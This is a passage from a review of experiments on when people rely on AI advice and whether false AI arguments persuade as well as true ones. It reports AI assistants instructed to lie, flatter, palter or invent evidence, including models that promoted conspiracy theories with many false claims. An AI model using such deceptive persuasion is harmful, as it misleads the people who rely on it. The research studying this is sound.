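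People also change their answers when nobody has persuaded them, especially if they were guessing. Jones and colleagues therefore compare switching with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the user's confidence in her first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline falls from 50% for a user with no confidence to zero for one who is certain. A switching rate of 45% is weak evidence of persuasion when c is 0.2 and the baseline is 40%, but strong evidence when c is 0.95 and the baseline is 2.5%. The baseline is accurate only if stated confidence reflects how firmly people hold their answers. A control group that answered each question twice without advice would test this directly.

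### Why ratings cannot replace choices

Two experiments show how far participants' ratings of advisers can diverge from their choices. Asking participants which adviser they trust would be easier than observing their choices, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected ratings of some kind.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy than the human ones by 0.92 standard deviations, and the AI's advice as more convincing by 0.91. These are large differences, but average donations did not differ significantly (£25.80 after AI advice, £28.30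 after human advice and £30.40 without advice). Participants also reported that the AI had changed their minds slightly more than human advisers did, although the two groups' final donations did not differ once the researchers adjusted for what each person had first planned to give.

Convincing advisers may still have influence. When the advisers named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so participants who followed either's advice would have given about the same amount. A better test would use two advisers who recommend different things. Participants may also have rated advisers more highly for agreeing with them, since 87% of the AI advisers endorsed the participant's plan, compared with 47% of the human ones. Participants who found their adviser more agreeable also thought it less manipulative.

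*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (explainable AI), by Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), compared stated trust with behaviour in the same people. It asked 360 participants to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. After five practice rounds, each participant faced 20 new mushrooms and could either answer or hand the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. A correct decision earned 15 points and a wrong one lost 10 or 25, depending on the group. Participants were told that their points would affect their pay. Almost nine in ten knew little or nothing about mushrooms, and their own answers were wrong 44.8% of the time, while the AI was wrong on 4 of the 20. At these error rates and with the larger penalty, a delegated decision earned 7 points on average, while a participant's own answer lost about 3. Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions, although by the end most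 said that they tended to trust the AI.

Delegating a decision without seeing the adviser's choice is a stricter test of trust than following advice one can read, and people may prefer to decide for themselves for reasons unrelated to trust. But an experimenter who had collected only the ratings would have predicted far more delegation than took place. Ratings are more useful for explaining a choice the experimenter has already observed than for predicting one.

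### Confounds

Prior beliefs can make an adviser look persuasive when it isn't. When two advisers disagree on a two-option question, one of them always supports the answer the user already favoured. If that is usually the same adviser, users will often choose its answer even if it persuades no one. An experiment can prevent this by having each adviser agree with the user's first answer equally often.

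Question difficulty can also mislead. Raees and Papangelis note that people who lack expertise rely more on AI as a task becomes more complex. If the rival told most of its lies on the hardest questions, it would seem more convincing than it was. The experimenter can control for this by giving everyone the same questions and switching which adviser defends the true answer from one participant to the next.

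Most experiments also lack real stakes. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used lay participants, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to their expertise. People with nothing to lose have little reason to read two long arguments closely, and according to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, they will then rely more on surface cues. Such experiments may therefore overestimate how much an adviser's manner affects reliance. Penalties and real payments help, and Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit money after the conversation. But it would be unethical to give someone dangerous advice about their medication to see whether they followed it. For this reason, Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical scenarios and screened out vulnerable people.

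Finally, experimenters often vary honesty together with accuracy. In the 100-question example, the rival is also wrong more often, so users who learned to avoid it might be avoiding its errors rather than its lies. A cleaner comparison would use two advisers that each answer 60 questions correctly, where one makes honest mistakes on the other 40 and the other knows every answer but lies about 40. Even then, the experimenter can't make an honest adviser sound certain when it is unsure, because that would make it dishonest. To vary persuasiveness separately from honesty, she has to change something else, such as the number of facts the adviser gives or the quality of its writing.

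## Experiments on whether a good record earns reliance

Users who can't check an answer can still consider how often the adviser has been right, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence a novice has. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people use this evidence. An AI assistant built up a perfect, mediocre or terrible record before giving a final piece of advice.

The researchers wrote 30 two-option questions, half about physics and half about probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant answered all 30 questions, stated a confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with the assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant argued for assigned answers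 and was allowed to lie in their defense. These answers were correct in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Whatever its record, the assistant agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these four, so that participants could not mistake agreement for accuracy. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer.

If a good record earns reliance, more participants should adopt the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation when the assistant was right in the first four. The table shows the share who adopted it in each experiment.

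| Experiment | Average confidence in own answer beforehand | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

### With feedback and without it

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates learned the correct answer after every conversation, and the assistant's record made a clear difference. The gap between 95% and 61% is statistically significant, but the steps in between are less certain. The assistant with the perfect record moved participants' confidence significantly further than the one that was right half the time, but the half-right and always-wrong assistants did not differ reliably on either measure.

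Even so, 61% is a high share for an adviser that had just given four wrong answers out of four. About 40% might have switched by chance, because the researchers had picked the question on which each participant was least confident. But most participants chose the answer the adviser recommended, even though the question had only two options and the adviser's record of always being wrong was a good reason to choose the other one.

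Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback, and the effect of the record disappeared. Because the two experiments took place at different times, Experiment 3 assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. It also made the assistant's task harder, because the final question was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the assistant persuaded 67% of participants after a perfect record and 21% after a terrible one. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

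Jones and colleagues cite these figures from Experiment 3, 67% against 21%, in their abstract as evidence that people learn to trust helpful models. However, the last piece of advice was always wrong, so the 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had a sensible reason to do so, since the assistant had just been right four times in a row. But its good record made them easier to mislead, and an adviser that was honest about everything except its owner's products could exploit this.

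A bad record seems to reduce reliance on an adviser more than a good record increases it. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which is not a significant rise. A fairer comparison, in which the AI was right equally often at both points, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, just large enough to be significant. If people rely this heavily on an AI they have never used, a new chatbot starts with most of the reliance that an established one gets, and keeps it until something reveals its errors.

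Even without feedback, participants in Experiment 2 rated the assistant with the perfect record as wrong less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). In their early conversations, they also resisted false answers more than true ones, but they didn't carry their suspicion over to the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable until someone else confirms it.

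Outside a laboratory, people often don't get this confirmation. Financial or dietary advice may take years to prove right or wrong, a job application can fail for many reasons, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

The participants had little at stake, since the researchers didn't pay them for correct answers. They also used the assistant for less than half an hour. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years may have noticed more of its errors, or may have stopped looking for them.

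### What conversation adds to a record

Half the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a single message stating which answer was correct, without reasons. These hints persuaded 17% of participants overall, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, hints persuaded 25% after a perfect record and 6% after a terrible one. The record's effect on how many people switched was not significantly smaller for hints than for conversations. This suggests that participants were mainly learning whether the source predicted the right answer, rather than building a relationship with the assistant. The record shifted participants' confidence more in conversations (37 points) than with hints (18 points), but that difference was barely significant.

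Comparing these groups gives a rough idea of how much persuasiveness matters relative to accuracy. With feedback, an assistant that could argue but had always been wrong persuaded 21% of participants, about as many as a bare hint from a source that had always been right (25%). Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 48%, while the hint from the reliable source persuaded only 19%. So when participants could not see the records, being able to argue mattered far more than being right. But each participant met only one of these advisers, so nobody had to choose between them.

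It is less clear what made the conversations persuasive. Jones and colleagues had another model label the strategies used in 3,563 conversations. When the AI opened with flattery, the odds that it would persuade someone who disagreed were about 2.5 times as high, and no other strategy in the opening message predicted success. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, though, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed willing to agree. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard were more difficult to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

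Experiment 4 also compared AI advisers with human ones. The researchers paired some participants and asked one of each pair to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five conversations, participants finally chose the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser and participant agreed from the start. The AI also gained more from a good record. On the final question, it persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

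The human advisers may have gained little from their good records because they argued badly. They were ordinary participants who often knew no more than the person they were advising, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A participant could learn from the feedback that such an adviser had been right and still see no reason to believe the next argument. We can't infer from this comparison how the AI would do against an expert, such as a pharmacist.

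### True answers and suspected lies

If true answers were much easier to argue for than false ones, users who get no feedback would have some protection, because an unreliable adviser would often be unconvincing. Jones and colleagues found only a weak advantage for true answers. On the final question of Experiment 1, the assistant was slightly more persuasive when arguing for false answers (82%) than for true ones (76%), though not significantly. In Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants of true answers and 33% of false ones. The AI's rates were closer together, at 78% and 63%, and the difference narrowly missed significance.

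Across the first and final conversations of all four experiments, the AI's success rate was 81% for true answers and 71% for false ones. Nearly all of the gap came from participants who had been confident beforehand. The estimated advantage for true answers was about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% sure of their own answer, and about 17 points with people who were 90% sure. The larger figure mostly reflects people who were confident in a correct answer and kept it. This is little help to a typical user, who consults an adviser because he is unsure. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

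Some of the truth advantage may have come from the AI conceding when it had to defend a false answer. Across the experiments, the models conceded in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true answer. In one puzzle, users had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half its day-10 size. GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9. Only 12 of the 677 conversations in the combined analysis contained a concession, but excluding them pushed the overall advantage just below statistical significance. A commercial adviser that conceded less readily than GPT-4.5 might not give users this help.

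Participants who realised that an assistant was wrong could not tell why. After Experiment 1, those who had talked to the assistant that was always wrong rated two explanations for its false statements almost equally on a seven-point scale, with honest error at 5.7 and instructions to mislead at 5.9. The assistant had in fact been following instructions, and could have answered correctly without them. The difference matters because the two faults call for different precautions. An adviser that makes honest errors about kidneys may still give good advice about contracts, but one instructed to mislead will be wrong wherever its owner gains from it, including on subjects where it could have answered correctly.

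### Accuracy figures and corrected errors

A company could publish its system's accuracy so that users don't have to work it out themselves. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of such a figure. They gave 545 Americans transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a television show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Participants guessed who was genuine in each of five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guesses, without reasons, and could switch to them. The researchers had chosen the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and they told half the participants how many it had got right.

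| | AI right on 20% | AI right on 40% | AI right on 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy undisclosed | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy disclosed | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| Change in user's accuracy, undisclosed | −5 points | −2 points | +10 points |
| Change in user's accuracy, disclosed | 0 | +2 points | +10 points |

The switching rates here are shares of all transcripts, including those on which the participant and the AI already agreed, so they cannot be compared with the figures from Jones and colleagues.

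Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy relied on all three versions about equally. Whichever version they had seen, they estimated on average that about three of its five guesses were right, which was correct for the best version but much too high for the others. As a result, participants who used the worst version became less accurate than they had been on their own. Telling participants the AI's accuracy removed that loss.

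Disclosing the AI's accuracy did not entirely stop people from following its bad advice. An AI that picks the genuine contestant out of three only 20% of the time does worse than chance, and each contestant it doesn't pick is on average 40% likely to be the genuine one. Participants who knew its accuracy should therefore almost never have switched to its guess, but they did on 14% of the transcripts. The experiment also gave them an unusually informative figure, the AI's exact score on the five transcripts in front of them. A company would publish a score from other questions, and might choose ones that favored it.

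Kim, Draper and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied an error that did no harm. In a simulation, 77 participants played a student planning courses with a human adviser. In two of the five versions, the adviser missed a scheduling problem that an AI caught, either at the adviser's request or through automatic monitoring. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

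The mistake still lowered participants' ratings of the adviser. An adviser who worked alone and made no error scored 6.4 out of 7 for expertise and 6.4 for participants' stated willingness to use the adviser again. The adviser who erred and then asked the AI to check scored 5.0 and 4.7. When the AI stepped in automatically, the adviser scored 5.6 and 5.3, neither significantly lower than the scores of advisers who made no mistake.

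The two versions with errors did not differ significantly from each other, and advisers who asked for a check and turned out to be right did not lose significant respect. These results give little support to the view, which Kim and colleagues lean toward, that asking for help makes people respect an adviser less. However, with only about 15 people in each group, the study could not have detected a modest difference between the versions with errors. It also collected ratings and intentions, not decisions. If its finding about errors holds, an AI company has a reason to hide its corrections, because a chatbot that openly withdrew a mistaken answer could lose users to one that made the same mistake and said nothing.

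### When the answer outweighs the adviser

The result was different for moral advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone who has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 should back out after learning it would fetch $300 online. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o. Some believed it came from ChatGPT and others believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice influenced them equally whichever source they believed it came from.

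The second study tested an adviser with a track record. Each of 490 participants answered a dilemma, then asked a system called AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on another dilemma. AdviceAI gave half of them sensible responses and the other half nonsense, such as telling one participant with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. Everyone then read equally well-written advice on the first dilemma and answered it again.

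Participants noticed the nonsense, rating the quality of the sensible adviser at 38 and that of the absurd one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet there was no sign that the bad record reduced the adviser's influence. When AdviceAI recommended the selfish option, such as taking the extra $100, both groups moved about 18 points towards it on a 100-point scale. When it recommended the unselfish option, they moved about 6 points towards it after sensible answers and 11 after absurd ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

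In the third study, AdviceAI first gave 663 participants sensible answers, then recommended the selfish option to all of them. One group read good reasons for it. A second read only the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the length. A third read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal, so it needs to be replicated.

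They conclude that people follow a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough" and resist only when it contains an obvious error. This would also explain the second study, since a user who checks each answer for obvious errors does not need the adviser's track record. The good reasons may have been too familiar to add anything, because everyone can see the appeal of another $100. But participants who read them were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink, even though they moved no further than participants who read none.

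Content also mattered more than source in a study of health advice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults conversations between a fictional patient and either a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The advice on diet and chest pain was always accurate, but only some of it matched what most people would expect. For chest pain, the expected advice was to seek emergency care at once, while the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux, because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

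Participants trusted the human nurse most, and rated her advice more worth following than the AI's by about 0.15 on a four-point scale. They rated expected advice 0.28 higher than unexpected advice. Unexpected advice lost more credibility when it was about chest pain than when it was about diet, for the human nurse and both AIs.

These are opinions about what someone else should do, so they may not predict what people would do about their own chest pain. If they do predict it, an honest adviser is at a disadvantage whenever the truth is surprising. Suppose the man with the bad back had always heard that his painkiller was harmless. He would find a chatbot that agreed more credible than one that correctly warned him against it, and a record he couldn't see wouldn't change that. Landrum and colleagues did not test wrong advice, so their study doesn't measure how often distrust of surprising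 advice protects people from errors.

### Why factual and moral advice may differ

Errors that users could see counted against an adviser in both the factual experiments and the advising study. Students relied less on an assistant after learning that its answers were wrong, participants switched less often to an AI with a low published score, and the human adviser who missed a scheduling problem lost standing. The participants who read about interpretive dance also saw their adviser fail, but they still followed its next piece of advice.

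The kind of question may explain this. On a physics problem, the adviser may know something the user doesn't, so its record is a reason to believe or doubt it. Someone deciding whether to disappoint an uncle already has all the relevant facts, and may use advice to think the decision through, regardless of who wrote it. However, this explanation fits badly with the third study by Landes and colleagues. If people were thinking the decision through, they should have got more from advice with good reasons than from advice with none.

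A better explanation may be how participants found out about the errors. Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, whereas users of AdviceAI had only their own impression of whether it had failed. Similarly, the students who got no feedback on factual questions had some sense that the assistant was unreliable but relied on it as much as ever. If this is right, people need an authority to confirm an adviser's errors before they will rely on it less, on both moral and factual questions.

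The absurd version of AdviceAI also improved abruptly. Its last piece of advice was sensible, and its rating then rose from −33 to about 1, so some participants may have decided that the earlier answers were a glitch. The assistant in the factual experiments argued fluently throughout, so its users had no such reason to revise their view. An experiment could separate these explanations by having an adviser talk nonsense about physics without giving users any feedback, or by telling users that a panel of ethicists had rejected the adviser's earlier moral advice.

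### What one adviser cannot show about two

Each participant in these experiments had only one adviser, so the figures measure how well that adviser did against the participant's own unaided judgement. In Experiment 2, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%, but we can't infer from these figures which would win if both argued with the same person. The reliable assistant might point out the other's mistake, giving participants a correction they didn't have in the experiment. Or the two might sound equally convincing, and participants might keep their original answer.

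People may also notice differences between advisers only when they see them side by side. Participants in the health study gave the specialised AI nurse no more credit than ChatGPT, and Landrum and colleagues suggest this may be partly because each person judged only one source. Similarly, an adviser with a record of being right 70% of the time may seem good enough until the user meets one that is right 90% of the time.

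But the records in these experiments were much easier to tell apart than those of real rivals are likely to be. Jones and colleagues compared assistants that were always right with assistants that were always wrong. Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and its rival 60%, and their errors are independent. After five questions with feedback on every answer, the better adviser has a 64% chance of having the better record, with a 21% chance of a tie and a 14% chance that the worse adviser is ahead. A user who followed the record would still often pick the wrong adviser, and most users get feedback on far fewer of their questions.

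A single-adviser experiment also can't show where users go when they stop trusting an adviser. Someone who stops relying on the only adviser available has to fall back on her own guess, so on hard questions she has a strong reason to keep listening. If she can easily switch to a rival, she gives up much less by leaving, so a visible error might reduce reliance more in the market than it did in these experiments. But she might switch to an adviser that makes more errors, if she hasn't seen them.

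## Experiments on whether false advice persuades as well as true advice

Jones and colleagues found that true answers were only slightly easier to argue for than false ones, and that this advantage appeared almost entirely among people who were already confident. Other researchers have looked for a larger advantage in quizzes, investments, news and conspiracy theories, usually by having the same AI argue for the truth in some conversations and against it in others.

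### Quizzes and index funds

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for talking them into an assigned answer. Each of the 888 quiz takers answered ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. A second study used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

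The problem that Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave their participants looks like a matter of taste but has a right answer. Each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in every period, then picked one of two companies whose funds tracked the same imaginary share index. Company A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Company B took 6 units and 3%. An investor who pays in x units each time ends up with an amount proportional to

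(x − 2) × 0.91 with A, or (x − 6) × 0.97 with B

Company A is better for someone who invests 45 units (39.1 against 37.8), while B is better for someone who invests 100 (91.2 against 89.2). For a given investment, the better company stays better whatever the index does, so the investor's appetite for risk makes no difference. The researchers then picked one of the companies at random, and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted it. The model could tell which company was better, choosing correctly 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally about 1,000 investment amounts.

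The table shows the share of correct answers in both sets of experiments. The human advisers in the fund experiment were ordinary participants who earned a commission if the investor chose the company they promoted.

| | No adviser | AI argues for right answer | AI argues for wrong answer | Human argues for right answer | Human argues for wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% | 78% | 62% |
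| Quiz, DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 84% | 58% | – | – |
| Index funds, GPT-5 mini | 64% | 87% | 34% | 80% | 49% |

With all three models, false advice reduced the number of right answers by more than true advice increased it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove lies are more persuasive, because most people would have been right without advice, which left accuracy more room to fall than to rise. How much to adjust for this depends on why those people would have been right.

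Comparing how often Claude corrected wrong answers with how often it spoiled right ones can overstate the truth's advantage, because some people know an answer and others guess it. Out of 100 unaided quiz answers, 70 of them right, Claude corrected 12 of the 30 wrong answers (40%) and spoiled 15 of the 70 right ones (21%). That would be a large advantage for the truth if all the answers were equally open to argument. But suppose 40 of the right answers came from knowledge that no argument could shake, and the other 60 answers were guesses, half of them right by luck. Claude then corrected 12 of the 30 wrong guesses and spoiled 15 of the 30 right ones, so the truth had no advantage. The same calculation for the index funds gives 23 or 24 of 36 wrong guesses corrected and 29 of 36 right ones spoiled.

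These experiments compare groups of people rather than each person's answers before and after the advice, so they can't show which case is more realistic. The second is more realistic if people differ in how firmly they hold an answer, as Jones and colleagues' results suggest.

Quiz takers became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. On the first question it was about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders, but its success fell by about one point with each further question. The decline came from false answers, where it was 1.6 points a question; the decline for true answers was not significant. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one went along with it less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, against 72.6%). Part of that gap may exist because knowledgeable people resist more anyway, but no such gap appeared with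 human persuaders. People who already know some of the answers can recognise false advice on their own, and these questions were easier than those of Jones and colleagues.

A warning about the adviser's interests had less effect. Another 600 investors in the fund experiment used the same chatbot, but learned that it belonged to their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. Of these investors, 90% chose the better company when the chatbot promoted it, and 35% still chose it when the chatbot promoted the worse one. These shares were almost the same as without the warning, which Greubel and colleagues had expected to weaken the chatbot's influence. However, the investors did not know which company earned the bank its bonus, so they could not tell which recommendation to distrust. A customer whose bank's chatbot recommends the bank's own fund can see the bank's interest and might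 react more strongly.

### News claims and conspiracy theories

Danry and colleagues asked 1,192 participants to judge statements such as news headlines and found that deceptive AI explanations could be more convincing than honest ones. A wrong verdict from the AI raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it came alone. Participants found explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the verdict. The honest and deceptive explanations were similar in length and tone, so style probably does not explain the difference. Deceptive explanations may be more convincing because their writer can invent whatever fact would settle the matter.

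*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison, made in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 then had a text conversation with an AI, which argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so the AI that argued against them was nearly always defending the true position.

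| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

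In the first two experiments, the AI moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% during the conversation. True advice produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

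Being misled did not make people trust AI less. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale after a conversation promoting a theory and by 0.37 after one opposing it. Participants also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8) and said it gave them more new information. The second experiment produced similar ratings, though the difference in trust was marginal. A pooled analysis of all four experiments gives the opposite result, with higher ratings for the AI that opposed the theories, which is hard to reconcile with these results or with the paper's discussion of them. The misleading AI may also have been rated higher because it agreed with participants, who had picked theories they half believed, while the opposing AI implied they might be wrong.

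### What an accuracy rule and a correction can do

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced its ability to promote theories by about two-thirds but barely affected its ability to oppose them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

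When this version of the AI did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect. It could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, a practice known as paltering. The earlier versions didn't depend on falsehoods either. In the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. An adviser can therefore mislead even when every sentence is accurate, as the advisers in Milgrom and Roberts's model do when they withhold facts without lying.

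The newer models in the fourth experiment differed mainly in their willingness to mislead. Claude, Gemini and Grok usually complied. When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, so belief in it fell by 14 points on average. True advice had a large advantage with this model because its maker had built it in a way that favoured accuracy, not because users had become better at recognising lies. A company that wanted a more compliant model could remove that advantage.

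Corrections worked well. After each conversation promoting a theory, participants read that the AI might have used false information, and then a second AI rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft finished at 10%.

True arguments also had more effect than false ones on what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, the proportion rose by less than nine points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may want firmer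 grounds for a claim they share under their own name than for one they merely find plausible. This caution might not help the man with the bad back, because his decision about a painkiller is private.

### Why the more persuasive adviser may be less accurate

The table of conspiracy results shows that Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini but moved people further towards the theories. If falsehood were what persuaded people, Gemini should have moved them further. Three models are too few to prove anything, but much larger experiments on political opinion point in the same direction.

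Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The number of checkable claims a model made best predicted how much it changed people's opinions. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change on a 100-point scale. Using personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

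Changes that led models to make more claims also tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Choosing the most persuasive of several candidate replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. The average combination made 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, while the most persuasive made 22.1, 30% of them inaccurate. A user would therefore receive six or seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 15 accurate claims instead of five.

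The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones added to persuasion, which would explain why the prompt to fabricate information had not helped. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion also isn't inevitable, since training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without changing how persuasive they were.

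An honest adviser can provide plenty of information when plenty exists, which may be why GPT-4o was still effective against conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate. It has more difficulty when there is little relevant evidence. If only three facts bear on whether a man can safely take a painkiller, an honest chatbot would have to stop there or pad its answer with irrelevant ones, while a careless chatbot could list ten claims, some of them false.

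### Expert persuaders and the speed of AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tests this explanation by comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was human. On British policy issues, AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did, 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

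The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Practice alone had not significantly improved the debaters' results.

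This restriction changed both the length and the timing of the messages, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't explain why additional claims persuade. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, in which case length would be one of Petty and Cacioppo's surface cues.

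Another possibility is that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if this were the explanation, AI's effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. It had not when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. This is weak evidence against the explanation because little of either effect was left to compare.

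The experiments give conflicting results on how much a confident tone matters. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than human persuaders did, and that these words explained part of its advantage. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI used fewer such words than the humans, and controlling for them did not reduce its lead. DeepSeek used them more than Claude but was less persuasive. The amount of information is therefore the better-supported explanation, at least for conversations of this length.

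Users were poor at noticing inaccurate information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Persuasion also changed how much money people gave away. In the last of the four experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking with AI raised it by about 21p. The fundraisers' company had collected for the same charity for years, but they were typing to people they had never met. The AI's lead might not extend to someone the listener already knows and trusts, such as their own pharmacist.

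### When truth has an advantage

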